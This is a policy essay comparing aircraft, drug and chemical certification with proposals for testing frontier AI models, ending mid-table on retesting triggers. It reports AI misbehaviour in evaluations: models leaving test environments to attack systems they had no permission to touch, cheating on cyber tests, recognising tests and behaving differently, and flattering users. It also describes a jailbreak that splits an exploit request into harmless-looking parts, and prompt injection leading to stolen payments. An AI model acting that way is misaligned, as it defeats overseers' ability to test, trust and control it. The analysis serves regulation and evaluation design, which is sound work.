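DO-178C doesn't assign a failure rate to any level, so meeting level A doesn't show that software meets the one-in-a-billion figure. The main evidence for the method is the good service record of software developed under it. The method is better at catching code that departs from its requirements than at catching bad requirements. The Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control software, for example, did what its specification called for, but the specification was flawed.

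Aircraft designers therefore also plan for failures by providing backups, keeping them physically apart and giving the crew warnings and procedures. Engineers use fault tree analysis to work back from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it, and failure modes analysis to work forward from a broken part to its effects. They also look for events that could defeat several systems at once, such as a fire, burst tyre or maintenance error. Some aircraft use flight computers with different hardware and software, which probably helps, although Butler and Finelli's argument implies that nobody can reliably say how much.

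### Certifying components that learn

These methods work poorly for neural networks. An engineer can point to the lines of code that control reverse thrust, but no particular weight in a network corresponds to a requirement such as "recognise a runway". Measuring how much of the code has run also reveals little, because a network does much the same arithmetic for every image, including the ones it gets wrong. The FAA's *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications* acknowledges that existing software practices don't cover learning from data, and *Technical Discipline*, the agency's page on its machine-learning work, says that assuring the safety of such systems can't rely on traditional design assurance.

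The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, first released in August 2024, distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed once it is in use, from "learning" AI, which keeps adapting. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft* quotes the agency's warning that adaptation may weaken a system's original safety profile. A type certificate also covers a fixed design, and a system that keeps changing in flight soon differs from the one the FAA approved. The roadmap makes the designer and the AI developer responsible for meeting the requirements. In 2024, Urban Air Mobility News reported that the FAA would be directly involved in AI projects because they were novel, and that it planned to tell applicants to disclose any use of AI early.

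The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone further towards detailed rules. In November 2025, it proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the specifications cover systems that assist people (Level 1) or work alongside them (Level 2). EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply this framework to particular areas of aviation. EASA's *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness* sets out the terms of the project and bases it on an earlier concept paper, which dealt with models that are frozen at approval.

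In a 2026 paper for a regional aviation meeting, EASA said it wants evidence that an AI system works safely within a "declared operational domain". For a network that recognises runways, the domain might be paved runways in daylight with at least five kilometres of visibility. The developer would have to show that its training images represented those conditions, test the network across them, control any changes and monitor its performance in use.

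A frontier model's weights usually stay fixed between releases, so each version would count as learned AI. However, giving the model a memory or new tools can change its behaviour without changing the weights. Declaring a domain would be much harder for a general-purpose model, so EASA's approach is a better precedent for a specific application, such as an AI tool for air traffic controllers, than for the model it uses.

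### What special conditions could do for frontier AI

Special conditions would let a regulator address a new feature in one model without revising the rules for every model. For example, if a developer gave a model the ability to start its own training runs, the regulator could publish a draft condition, take comments and add the final version to that model's certification basis. As with the 787's batteries, the same condition could then apply to later versions with that feature. The process would have to be faster, since the battery conditions took effect more than three years after Boeing told the FAA of its plans.

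In aviation, the requirement of equivalent safety limits what the FAA can demand, and its meaning is clear because the existing rules reflect decades of accidents. A new AI regulator would have no such rules to match. If its statute authorized only special conditions, officials would have to write a separate rulebook for each developer. A drafter would need to set a common baseline first and use special conditions for features the baseline doesn't cover.

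Writing a good condition also requires some understanding of how the design can fail. The FAA knew a fair amount about lithium-ion batteries from other industries and still missed an important cause of fires. Developers understand much less about why a frontier model behaves as it does. *Certified Safe* lists among its main challenges writing a complete set of requirements and designing reliable experiments for each one. It proposes settling the certification basis during training, which would let the regulator and developer first observe what the model could do. The regulator would authorise the training itself based on the model's expected abilities and agreed security measures, so the developer would have to commit to expensive training without knowing exactly what it would later need to prove.

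Copying the one-in-a-billion target would be a mistake. The British derived it from an existing accident rate, which an AI regulator would lack. The FAA's safety analysis also leaves out sabotage, whereas deliberate misuse is one of the main dangers of a frontier model.

The ban on catastrophic single failures is more useful because it doesn't depend on a probability. A developer might train its model to refuse dangerous requests and have a second model screen the answers. Testers could switch off each safeguard in turn and check whether the other still prevented serious harm. They would also need to look for a single prompt that defeats both, since one is more likely to exist if the two models learned from similar data. If the developer published the weights, neither safeguard should count, because users could remove both.

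## Naming the tests a frontier model would have to pass

Congress could leave the details of drug trials to the FDA because scientists already knew how to run them. The FAA could write hundreds of requirements for airliners because engineers knew how to check most of them. A law for frontier models could follow either pattern, but someone would have to choose the tests. Each test needs a procedure, a result that counts as failing, and some reason to think the result predicts harm. Developers already run many tests and publish the results in system cards, the documents they release with new models. The 2026 cards describe many procedures, but they define fewer failing results and offer little evidence that those results predict harm.

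### Inability, safeguards and good behaviour

A developer can defend releasing a model by arguing that it can't do a harmful thing, that safeguards stop people from making it do so, or that it behaves well even when it could do harm. Each claim needs a different test. To show that the model lacks an ability, testers have to remove the safeguards, because otherwise they could mistake a refusal for inability. To test the safeguards, they have to attack the product that customers will use. To test behaviour, they give the model an opportunity to do harm and see whether it does.

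Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September, covers one set of weights sold under two names. Claude Fable 5.1 is offered to the public with extra safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos 5.1 is offered to vetted users with looser ones. Anthropic measured hacking ability on Mythos 5.1 with the safeguards off, and had outside teams attack the safeguards on Fable 5.1. CAISI (2026) also reported capabilities and safeguards separately for GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The capability result matters much more for such a model because users can remove the safeguards.

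How refusals are scored can reverse a test's result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a 60-question test of practical know-how in biology, with a warning level of 80%. GPT-6 Astra scored 63%, apparently well below that level. But the model had refused many questions, and when OpenAI counted refusals as correct, the score rose to 90%. A rule that named this test without specifying how to score refusals would let a developer pass by training the model to refuse.

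### Cyber misuse

Cyber tests come closest to the harm they are meant to predict, because a model can carry out a whole attack on a computer. In one of Anthropic's tests, the model receives a set of crashes in version 147 of the Firefox browser and has to turn one into a working exploit, code that uses a flaw to take control of a program. It succeeds only if it copies a secret file that ordinary web code could not reach. Mythos 5.1 did this in 245 of 250 trials, and Claude Opus 5 did it in 131. But Mozilla had already fixed the flaws in the next version, and the test left out the sandbox that normally confines a hijacked part of the browser.

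Cyber ranges, which are simulated networks, test longer attacks. AISI gives a model initial access to a range and measures how far it gets. The ranges have no defenders who respond to an intrusion, and setting off alarms does not count against the model. After Claude Mythos Preview completed one range in spring 2026, AISI concluded that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access. The model was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens, so failure at a lower limit would have been weak evidence that it lacked the ability. AISI has also found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so someone has to check how a model reached its score.

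Developers define the dangerous level in words rather than scores. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI decided that GPT-6 Astra met this standard and released it with stronger protections. Yet Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside test on real software and hardware, found that the model solved 39% of "Hard" challenges and none of the "Elite" ones. Anthropic reserves its higher tier for models that can run entire operations alone and develop new attack methods. It placed Mythos 5.1 below that tier despite the model's 98% score on Firefox.

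The tests differ, so these figures can't be used to rank the two models. Neither company has a failing score that a regulator could copy. Comparing a new model with existing ones is easier than setting such a score. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by the 27th. While the company was preparing to do so, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found the model significantly weaker than the latest frontier models. Two governments could therefore produce a useful, if preliminary, answer within days.

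### Biological misuse

OpenAI uses four tests with numerical warning levels to judge whether a model could give novices meaningful help with known biological threats. It set three of the levels at about the score that the top fifth of experts reach, and the fourth, 80%, at the score that the experts' most common answers would get.

| Test | Warning level | GPT-6 Astra | With refusals counted as correct |
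|---|---|---|---|
| 322 questions on virology experiments that went wrong | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| 108 questions on errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| 60 questions on practical know-how | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| 156 questions on errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra exceeded three of the four levels when refusals counted as correct, so OpenAI applied its stricter biological safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI may retire two of the tests because recent models score too high for the results to distinguish between the models.

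A model that outscores experts on written questions will not necessarily enable a novice to make a weapon. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that laboratory guidance can't replace materials and physical experiments. The guidance may also be wrong. Anthropic's reviewers found plans with quantities off by a factor of ten or more, errors that users without expertise tended to carry forward. The reviewers also disagreed. Two chemistry experts rated Mythos 5.1 about as helpful as a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero out of four. With so few reviewers, a legal limit based on their ratings would depend heavily on whom the developer invited.

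An uplift study gives better evidence. Researchers assign some people to work with the model and others to work without it, then compare how well each group performs a harmless laboratory task. Like a drug trial, the study has a control group and a measured outcome, and OpenAI says such studies could change its precautionary rating. The outcome is still a surrogate, because researchers cannot ethically have participants build a weapon.

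The tests are more speculative when they measure whether a model could help experts create a new threat. As a proxy, OpenAI tests how well models predict the effect of small changes to a human protein on its function. The warning level is 0.60 on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction, and Astra scored 0.40. OpenAI chose the level after internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts, and calls it preliminary. Anthropic relied more on its reviewers' judgement that Mythos 5.1 rarely produced new ideas. If a developer challenged a refusal to approve its model, neither method would give a court much evidence for deciding the case.

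### Loss of control

Loss of control means that a model acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it, for example by evading restrictions or sabotaging work. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers some of the skills this would require, including a simplified form of copying itself to other computers. But as models gain these skills, developers have to rely more on the claim that their models behave well.

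OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking exercises and left the answer in another system that they had no permission to attack. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attack on that system in 55% of runs, and Astra never did. AISI then put Astra in simulated exercises where internet access appeared to be open by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra went outside the exercise and took malicious action in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly, the number fell to 2 of 500.

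Under a rule that named only OpenAI's test, a model that misbehaved in 12% of runs on a similar test would therefore have received a perfect result. OpenAI warns in its card that the zero provides limited evidence about other situations. Neither test has an agreed failing rate, and one would be hard to derive without knowing how often real users create such situations.

Anthropic instead argues in writing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and supports the argument with many tests. In August it raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low" because of incidents that summer in which models being tested entered real systems, not because a test score had crossed a threshold.

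### Automated AI research

Developers measure a model's ability to do AI research, which is not harmful in itself, because automated research could bring more dangerous models sooner and leave less time to prepare for them. Anthropic sets its threshold at the point where either its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI has dramatically accelerated progress. As evidence of such acceleration, it looks for a sustained doubling of the pace.

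Recent models have beaten the best human scores on many of the short research tasks that Anthropic used to rely on, so it no longer runs them. In a newer test, CoBench, a model gets the company's code, logs and messages as they stood on a past date and has to find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower. A regulator could hardly use this test on other developers, because it consists of Anthropic's confidential records.

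In September, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, mainly because its own researchers found that the model could not replace them. METR, the independent evaluator, thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks. By 10 November, Anthropic had announced in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Five days earlier, METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

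A company can thus cross this threshold because of a forecast, without any particular model failing a test. That makes the threshold a poor condition for releasing a model, though crossing it could trigger a duty to tell the regulator.

### When a model recognises the test

A frontier model can sometimes detect that it is being tested and behave differently, which an aircraft wing cannot do. Regulators have faced a similar problem with cars. In 2015 the EPA announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and switch on their full pollution controls only during the test. Measurements on the road had exposed the difference. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it.

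OpenAI reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found mentions of being evaluated in 41% of Astra's samples at one high-effort setting and 51% at the highest. Apollo therefore did not treat the low rate of misbehaviour it saw as substantial evidence that the model was well behaved.

Counting such remarks also misses some cases. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text to examine an early version of Mythos 5.1 during a long simulated conversation with a user who needed emotional support. The translations suggested that the model was treating the conversation as a graded exercise, although nobody had mentioned grading, and it behaved well. In other transcripts, the translations suggested that the model was treating the situation as a fake one meant to test whether it would refuse, but it complied anyway. Recognizing a test can make a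 model look better or worse than it would be in use, so a regulator can't correct for it by marking every score down.

Testers can make it harder for a model to recognise a test by building the test from real work. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, had Astra redo the last step of each with simulated tools, and asked another model to pick the real record from each pair of real and simulated ones. It chose the simulated record 43% of the time, close to the 50% expected from a perfect imitation. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and a similar gap remained among tasks where neither model had mentioned being tested.

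Ordinary coding tasks give a model few chances to cause a catastrophe, and adding such a chance makes the test easier for the model to recognise. A rule could require developers to report how often a model showed signs of recognising each test, and could treat a pass as inconclusive if that rate was high.

### Ten thousand failed attacks on a safeguard

Suppose testers make 10,000 attempts to get dangerous help past a model's safeguards, and none succeeds. By the rule of three, which applies to side effects in drug trials, they can be 95% confident that the true success rate is no higher than about

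3 ÷ 10,000 = 0.0003.

If attackers then made a million similar attempts, about 300 could still succeed. Some real tests are smaller. Anthropic reports that the firm 10a Labs ran over 6,700 prompts against Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards and got nothing usable as a weapon. By the same calculation, up to about 450 in a million similar attempts could still succeed.

The calculation is valid only if the attempts are independent and resemble those of real attackers. If the 10,000 prompts were minor variations on 50 ideas, the testers would have tried closer to 50 attacks, and the limit would rise to about 6%. Or suppose that one real attempt in 1,000 uses a method no tester thought of, and that the method works half the time. Attackers would succeed 500 times in a million attempts, but the testers could keep testing forever without seeing a success. Once an attacker published the method, many others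 could copy it, and the overall success rate could rise much further.

A high average can also hide a weak safeguard. Capability tests should measure a model's best result, because an attacker may need only one good answer, and safeguard tests should measure the safeguard's worst result. If a safeguard stops 99.9% of independent attempts, someone who tries 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

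The rule would also have to define success. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1 and never got a working exploit from it alone. In four sessions, though, the testers obtained one by asking Fable 5.1 for harmless-looking pieces and having a weaker model supply the critical steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable 5.1's help. If that is right, these sessions show little about the safeguard, but a rule that counted every exploit obtained during testing would record four failures. Comparing these results with what testers can achieve using only the weaker model would show whether Anthropic is right.

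### Hazards that nobody has listed

All of these tests check for harms that someone has already thought of. A general-purpose model could pass them all and still be dangerous in a way that none of them covers, and an official pass might make its users less careful. The 787's battery was a much simpler product, yet the tests Boeing and the FAA agreed on missed a cause of fire. Even for known hazards, OpenAI describes its evaluations as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better prompts or longer runs might reveal more ability.

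One reply is that drug and aircraft tests also began crudely. Congress required evidence of drug safety in 1938, more than thirty years before the FDA first published its rule on adequate trials. Even a simple animal test would have shown that Elixir Sulfanilamide was poisonous. Regulators improved the tests as products failed, and AI testing has started to develop the same way. OpenAI created its test with the forbidden second system after its models broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic has added scenarios that check whether a model tries to escape its test environment.

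Learning from failures worked for drugs and aircraft partly because even a terrible failure killed a limited number of people and left evidence behind. That approach is much less reassuring for a harm on the scale of a pandemic, because the first failure could be the one the law was meant to prevent.

A rule can target a few named harms without certifying that a model is safe in general. The 90-second evacuation test for aircraft is useful even though it doesn't cover engine failure. Likewise, a rule against releasing a model that helps novices make biological weapons would be worth having even if it missed some other danger. Known hazards are still worth testing for, even though a model that passes shouldn't be called "safe" because it may have unknown ones.

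A statute could also let the regulator refuse a model with an unsafe feature that no rule mentions, as the FAA can with aircraft designs. It could require some open-ended testing, in which outsiders choose what to look for, and let the regulator act on what they find. But the regulator should have to identify a specific danger, since otherwise it could refuse any model on the grounds that something might be wrong with it.

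### Which tests a rule could name now

The tests are ready for different uses.

| Test | What a rule could require now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit development with safeguards off | Stronger safeguards above a set score | Evidence of how scores relate to attacks on well-defended networks |
| Practical biology questions, with refusals counted as correct | Stronger safeguards above a set score | Evidence that high scores help novices in a laboratory |
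| Attacks on safeguards by outside teams | A minimum effort before release, and repair of serious weaknesses | Evidence that the testers resemble real attackers |
| Behaviour when a model could do harm | Running several different tests and reporting the results | An agreed failing rate, and tests that models don't recognise |
| Automated AI research | Reporting progress to the regulator | A test that works at more than one company |

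The cyber and biology tests are good enough to trigger precautions because a false alarm leads to extra safeguards rather than a ban. They are much weaker as proof that a model is harmless. A developer would need that proof to publish a model's weights, since it could not rely on safeguards. A low score would be convincing only if skilled testers had tried hard to raise it.

The statute should name the harms and the claims developers must support, and leave the tests and scores to the regulator. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, so a score written into law would soon be out of date. For cyber misuse, the statute might require a developer to measure how well its model, with safeguards removed, turns known software flaws into working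 exploits. If the model exceeded the regulator's current limit, the developer could offer it only on its own servers. Before release, an outside team would have to attack the safeguards for a minimum number of hours, and the developer would have to fix any serious weakness the team found.

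## Deciding when a changed product must be tested again

Developers keep changing a model after it has passed its tests. Requiring a full set of new tests for every change would delay urgent fixes as long as major upgrades, but if no change required new tests, a developer could get a weak model cleared and then improve it until it became dangerous. Regulators of drugs, chemicals and aircraft have all had to decide which changes require new tests, and the FAA's rules did not stop Boeing from making a fatal change to the 737.

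### Drug changes graded by risk

To change an approved drug, a company usually files a supplement to its original new drug application (NDA). The eCFR's *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* grades each change by its potential to harm the drug's identity, strength, quality, purity or potency.

| Potential for harm | Example | When the company may sell the changed drug |
|---|---|---|
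| Substantial | A new inactive ingredient or sterilisation method | After the FDA approves the supplement |
| Moderate | A new package that doesn't affect the drug's quality | 30 days after the FDA receives the supplement, unless it objects |
| Moderate, in categories the FDA has chosen | A stronger warning on the label | As soon as the FDA receives the supplement |
| Minimal | Removal of a colouring | At once, with a description in the next annual report |

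A company can strengthen a warning immediately but generally needs approval to weaken one. It also needs approval to add a new use to the label, as Novartis did when it wanted to sell imatinib for a second disease.

The company first judges which grade applies. Within the 30 days, the FDA can reply that the change needs approval. If the FDA later rejects a manufacturing change when the changed drug is already on sale, it can order the company to stop distributing the drug. The FDA's *Supplements and Other Changes to an Approved Application* (2004), which implemented a 1997 act of Congress, also requires companies to assess the effects of their manufacturing changes.

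A company that expects to make the same kind of change repeatedly can ask the FDA to approve a protocol listing the tests it will run and the results it must get. Later changes that pass those tests may qualify for a lower grade.

### New uses of an old chemical

The EPA's significant new use rules can apply even when the product stays the same. The EPA's *Actions under TSCA Section 5* lists the factors the agency considers when deciding whether a use is a significant new one: how much of the chemical companies will make, how people will be exposed to it, how much that exposure will grow, and how companies will make, distribute and dispose of it. Once a rule is in force, a company must notify the EPA at least 90 days before starting the new use, and the agency must assess the risk before the use begins.

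The EPA can write such a rule even for a chemical it has found unlikely to present an unreasonable risk. That finding covers only the uses the agency could reasonably foresee, and under the rule the agency reviews the chemical again if a company tries another use. The EPA often issues these rules in batches. One batch, published in July 2025, took effect 60 days later.

This approach can miss dangers in existing uses. In December 2023 the EPA ordered Inhance Technologies to stop creating PFAS, a family of very persistent chemicals, when it treated plastic containers with fluorine. A federal appeals court threw out the orders in March 2024 because Inhance had been using the process for decades. The EPA had other powers over existing chemicals, but it could not use its powers over new uses just because it had recently learned of the danger. Similarly, a rule that required retesting an AI model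 only after a change would not require a retest if someone discovered a dangerous ability in an unchanged model that had been on sale for a year.

### The FAA's changed-product rule

By the late 1990s, manufacturers were designing fewer new aircraft and repeatedly modifying old ones. The FAA (2000) responded with a rule meant to apply the latest safety standards to significant changes. The FAA's *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013) later explained that small approved changes had been adding up to large differences from the original product.

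The eCFR's current *Designation of applicable regulations* requires a manufacturer to show that the change, and any "areas affected by the change", meet the requirements in force when it applies for approval. The manufacturer can use older requirements if the FAA finds that the change is not significant. It can also use them for parts the change doesn't affect, or where meeting the newer requirements would be impractical or add little safety.

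When judging whether a change is significant, the FAA must also consider earlier changes to the same aircraft. A change is automatically significant if it alters the aircraft's general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. Under the eCFR's *Changes requiring a new type certificate*, the manufacturer needs a new type certificate only if the change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate substantially the whole design again.

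### How the 737 MAX passed

In 2011, American Airlines was about to order hundreds of fuel-efficient jets from Airbus. Boeing decided to put new engines on its 737 instead of designing a new airliner. One analyst estimated that the new engines would cost about $3 billion, compared with $10 billion for a new design. The FAA had first certified the 737 in 1967, and the re-engined version, the MAX, was its twelfth derivative. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, counts 201 significant differences between the MAX and the previous version.

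The FAA agreed that the 737 MAX was a significant change, so current standards applied unless Boeing obtained an exception. Boeing obtained one for part of the rule on crew alerts by arguing that compliance would be impractical and too expensive. As a result, the 737 was the only airliner Boeing was then selling without a central system to display faults and help pilots prioritize them.

The new engines were larger, and Boeing had to mount them further forward and higher on the wings. This made the nose more likely to pitch up in some conditions, which could lead to a stall. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. At first, MCAS worked only at high speed in unusual manoeuvres and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after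 test pilots found that the plane handled poorly near stalls at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

On the day Boeing's managers approved the redesign, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the chief technical pilot knew about it.

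The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that Boeing had not consistently updated its hazard and safety assessments as MCAS changed. The certification plans did not describe MCAS's new role at low speed. Boeing had reused assumptions from earlier aircraft about how pilots would respond to a faulty sensor, without formally checking that they still held.

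One assumption was that a pilot would react to a malfunction within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, so in that time it would move

0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees,

which Boeing thought a pilot could handle. Under the original limit, a single activation would have stopped at 0.6 degrees however slowly the pilot reacted. Under the new one, a pilot who took ten seconds would face the full 2.5 degrees. Boeing had reason to worry about slow reactions, because in a 2012 simulator session one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing did not tell the FAA.

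Boeing's calculation of the risk was also generous. A failure rated hazardous must occur less than once in 10 million flight hours. Boeing took credit for a one-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in a particular part of its flight range, so the system itself could fail as often as once in 10,000 hours and still meet the limit:

10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷.

The reviewers did not consider this a standard way to show compliance. If Boeing had rated the failure as catastrophic, the FAA's ban on catastrophic single failures would have applied, however unlikely the failure was.

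That ban would have mattered because MCAS read only one sensor on any flight, although the 737 MAX has two that measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. An earlier version of MCAS, on a military tanker, used at least two sensors, could act only once per activation, and stopped if the pilot pulled back on the stick. In December 2015, a Boeing engineer authorised to act for the FAA asked colleagues whether a single faulty sensor could cause trouble, but Boeing kept the design.

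On 29 October 2018, a sensor on Lion Air flight 610 gave a false reading soon after take-off from Jakarta. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots fought it, and the plane crashed into the sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019, another false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa. All 157 people aboard died, for a total of 346 deaths. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days later.

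### What the reviews concluded

The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed-product rule. The rule worked for separate changes but did not adequately deal with their combined effects. For example, Boeing had not altered the sensors, and none of the changes affected how they worked, so they fell outside the "areas affected by the change". But MCAS had made a faulty sensor much more dangerous. The review recommended that certification also cover areas *affecting* a change.

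The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure put more blame on people, criticising Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of openness and what it called "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA. Records from 2013 show Boeing employees planning to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing function, because calling it new might bring closer scrutiny and more pilot training. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing had presented MCAS to the FAA as a modification that would activate only in limited conditions, so FAA engineers did not examine it in detail. In a draft review after the first crash, the FAA found gaps in the information it had received but no breach of the rules.

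The FAA (2021) later listed the single sensor and the repeated MCAS commands as the first two safety issues in its review of the aircraft.

Both explanations are probably right, but they call for different remedies. If the FAA had known everything about MCAS, it would probably have demanded further analysis under the existing rule. A rule that covered the unchanged sensors would have given it a reason to ask even if Boeing had disclosed little. Requiring a new type certificate might not have been enough, since the 787 had one and its agreed tests still missed the danger of battery fires. Congress reformed aircraft certification in 2020, but in August 2026 the changed-product rule still referred only to "areas affected by the change".

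The MAX also shows why a retesting rule shouldn't depend on what a company calls a change. If a "new model" needs months of tests and an "update" needs none, an AI developer has the same incentive Boeing had to describe a new function as part of an old one.

### Advance clearance for AI medical devices

Software that helps doctors read scans can count as a medical device, and its makers often want to retrain it on new images. The FDA can approve such changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI Enabled Device* (2024) reports that the agency issued its first final guidance on these plans in December 2024. The current edition is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

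In a plan, the maker describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their likely effects. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. The maker can then introduce each change described in the plan without a new submission if it follows the agreed method.

Suppose a company sells software that detects collapsed lungs on X-rays. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners. Before going on sale, each new version would have to find at least 92% of collapsed lungs in a fresh set of 1,000 X-rays, with no more false alarms than the original. Software that looked for tumours would be outside the plan and need its own review.

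The tests have to be harder to game than this example suggests. If an inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, and the company tries 20 such versions, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

The company should have to report failed attempts and use new test images. It should also have to compare each update with the version the FDA reviewed, rather than only with the previous version. If each update were allowed to miss one percentage point more collapsed lungs than the last, ten updates could make the software ten points worse without any of them failing.

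A frontier developer could file a similar plan for six months of updates to one model. The plan would allow limited further training, name the tests for each update, and set a ceiling on, for example, how often the model can turn known software flaws into working exploits. An update that pushed the model over the ceiling would need a full review. Such a plan would be less dependable for a general-purpose model than for an X-ray reader, because the model may gain an ability that nobody thought to include in the plan. The maker of an X-ray reader knows what its product is for and can measure whether it still works.

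### What can change in a frontier model

Customers use much more than a model's weights, which adds to the difficulty that Carpenter and Ezell see in defining the regulated product.

| Change | Are the weights different? | How it can alter risk |
|---|---|---|
| New training run | Yes | The model may gain abilities that no earlier version had |
| Further training of an existing model | Yes | The model may learn new skills or stop refusing dangerous requests |
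| System prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives the model | No | The model may behave differently when it could do harm |
| Safeguards outside the model, such as filters | No | More dangerous requests or answers may get through |
| Tools and surrounding software | No | The model may be able to act where before it could only advise |
| More computing at use | No | The model may solve harder problems by working longer |

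The last four can change the risk without changing the model's weights, so a regulator that only compared hashes of the weights would miss them. Instructions alone can have a large effect. In the UK AI Security Institute's exercises, more explicit limits on internet use nearly eliminated GPT-6 Astra's malicious actions. Such changes can also make behavior worse. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok posted praise of Hitler, and the company blamed an update to the surrounding code and instructions, not the underlying model.

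Safeguards matter just as much. If Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to the public in place of Fable 5.1, which has the same weights but different safeguards, the risk could rise sharply. Giving a model more computing power can also make it more capable, as the institute found with Claude Mythos Preview.

Tools are the closest parallel to the 737's sensors. A chatbot that follows instructions hidden in a web page may do little harm if it can only write text. If the developer connects the same model to a company's email and payment systems, it could send money to a thief. Reviewers who checked only the new connection might find that it worked perfectly, so the regulator would need to test the whole product, including the unchanged model.

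Small changes to the weights can matter too. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues largely removed the safety training from GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it further on ten examples, for less than 20 cents. In April 2025, OpenAI began withdrawing an update to GPT-4o three days after releasing it because the model had become too flattering. OpenAI said that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have combined to cause the problem.

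### Review periods and release dates

Anthropic's strongest models of 2026 show how quickly a regulator would have to work. The system card is dated September. The research group Epoch AI published test results for Fable 5.2 in November, so the model was out by then.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Days since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Claude Mythos Preview | |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 63 |
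| September | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 84 to 113 |
| By 17 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | At most 77 |

A 30-day review would fit between any two of these releases. It might not have delayed Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had been using internally for six weeks before announcing. A 180-day review, the period the FDA has for a new drug, would be too long. If Anthropic had submitted Fable 5 for one on 9 June, the review would have ended on 6 December, after two newer versions had come out.

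Long reviews would also overlap. Anthropic released a new version about every 75 days, so if each review took 180 days, the regulator would have two or three Anthropic models under review at any time. If five developers released models at that pace, it would have about twelve under review, or two if each review took 30 days. These figures leave out smaller models and every change to prompts, tools and safeguards.

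In 2024 Robert Califf, then the FDA commissioner, and two colleagues warned in the medical journal JAMA that the effort needed to repeatedly evaluate AI models used in medicine "could be beyond any current regulatory scheme". By then the FDA had authorised about 1,000 AI-enabled devices but no large language model, according to MedTech Dive. The officials wanted industry to do more of the assessment, but thought neither developers nor clinicians were fully equipped for it.

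The warning applies only partly to frontier AI. It concerned many products that might perform differently in every hospital, whereas a frontier AI regulator would deal with a few developers. But each frontier model has far more possible uses than an X-ray reader, and the regulator would need to test for harms much harder to measure.

### Three triggers for new tests

A statute could require new tests after any listed change, after a measured gain in capability, or at fixed intervals. Four cases show where each of these triggers fails.

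| Case | List of changes | Capability gain | Every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer connects the model to payment systems | Caught, if new tools are on the list | Missed, if testers measure only the model | Caught late |
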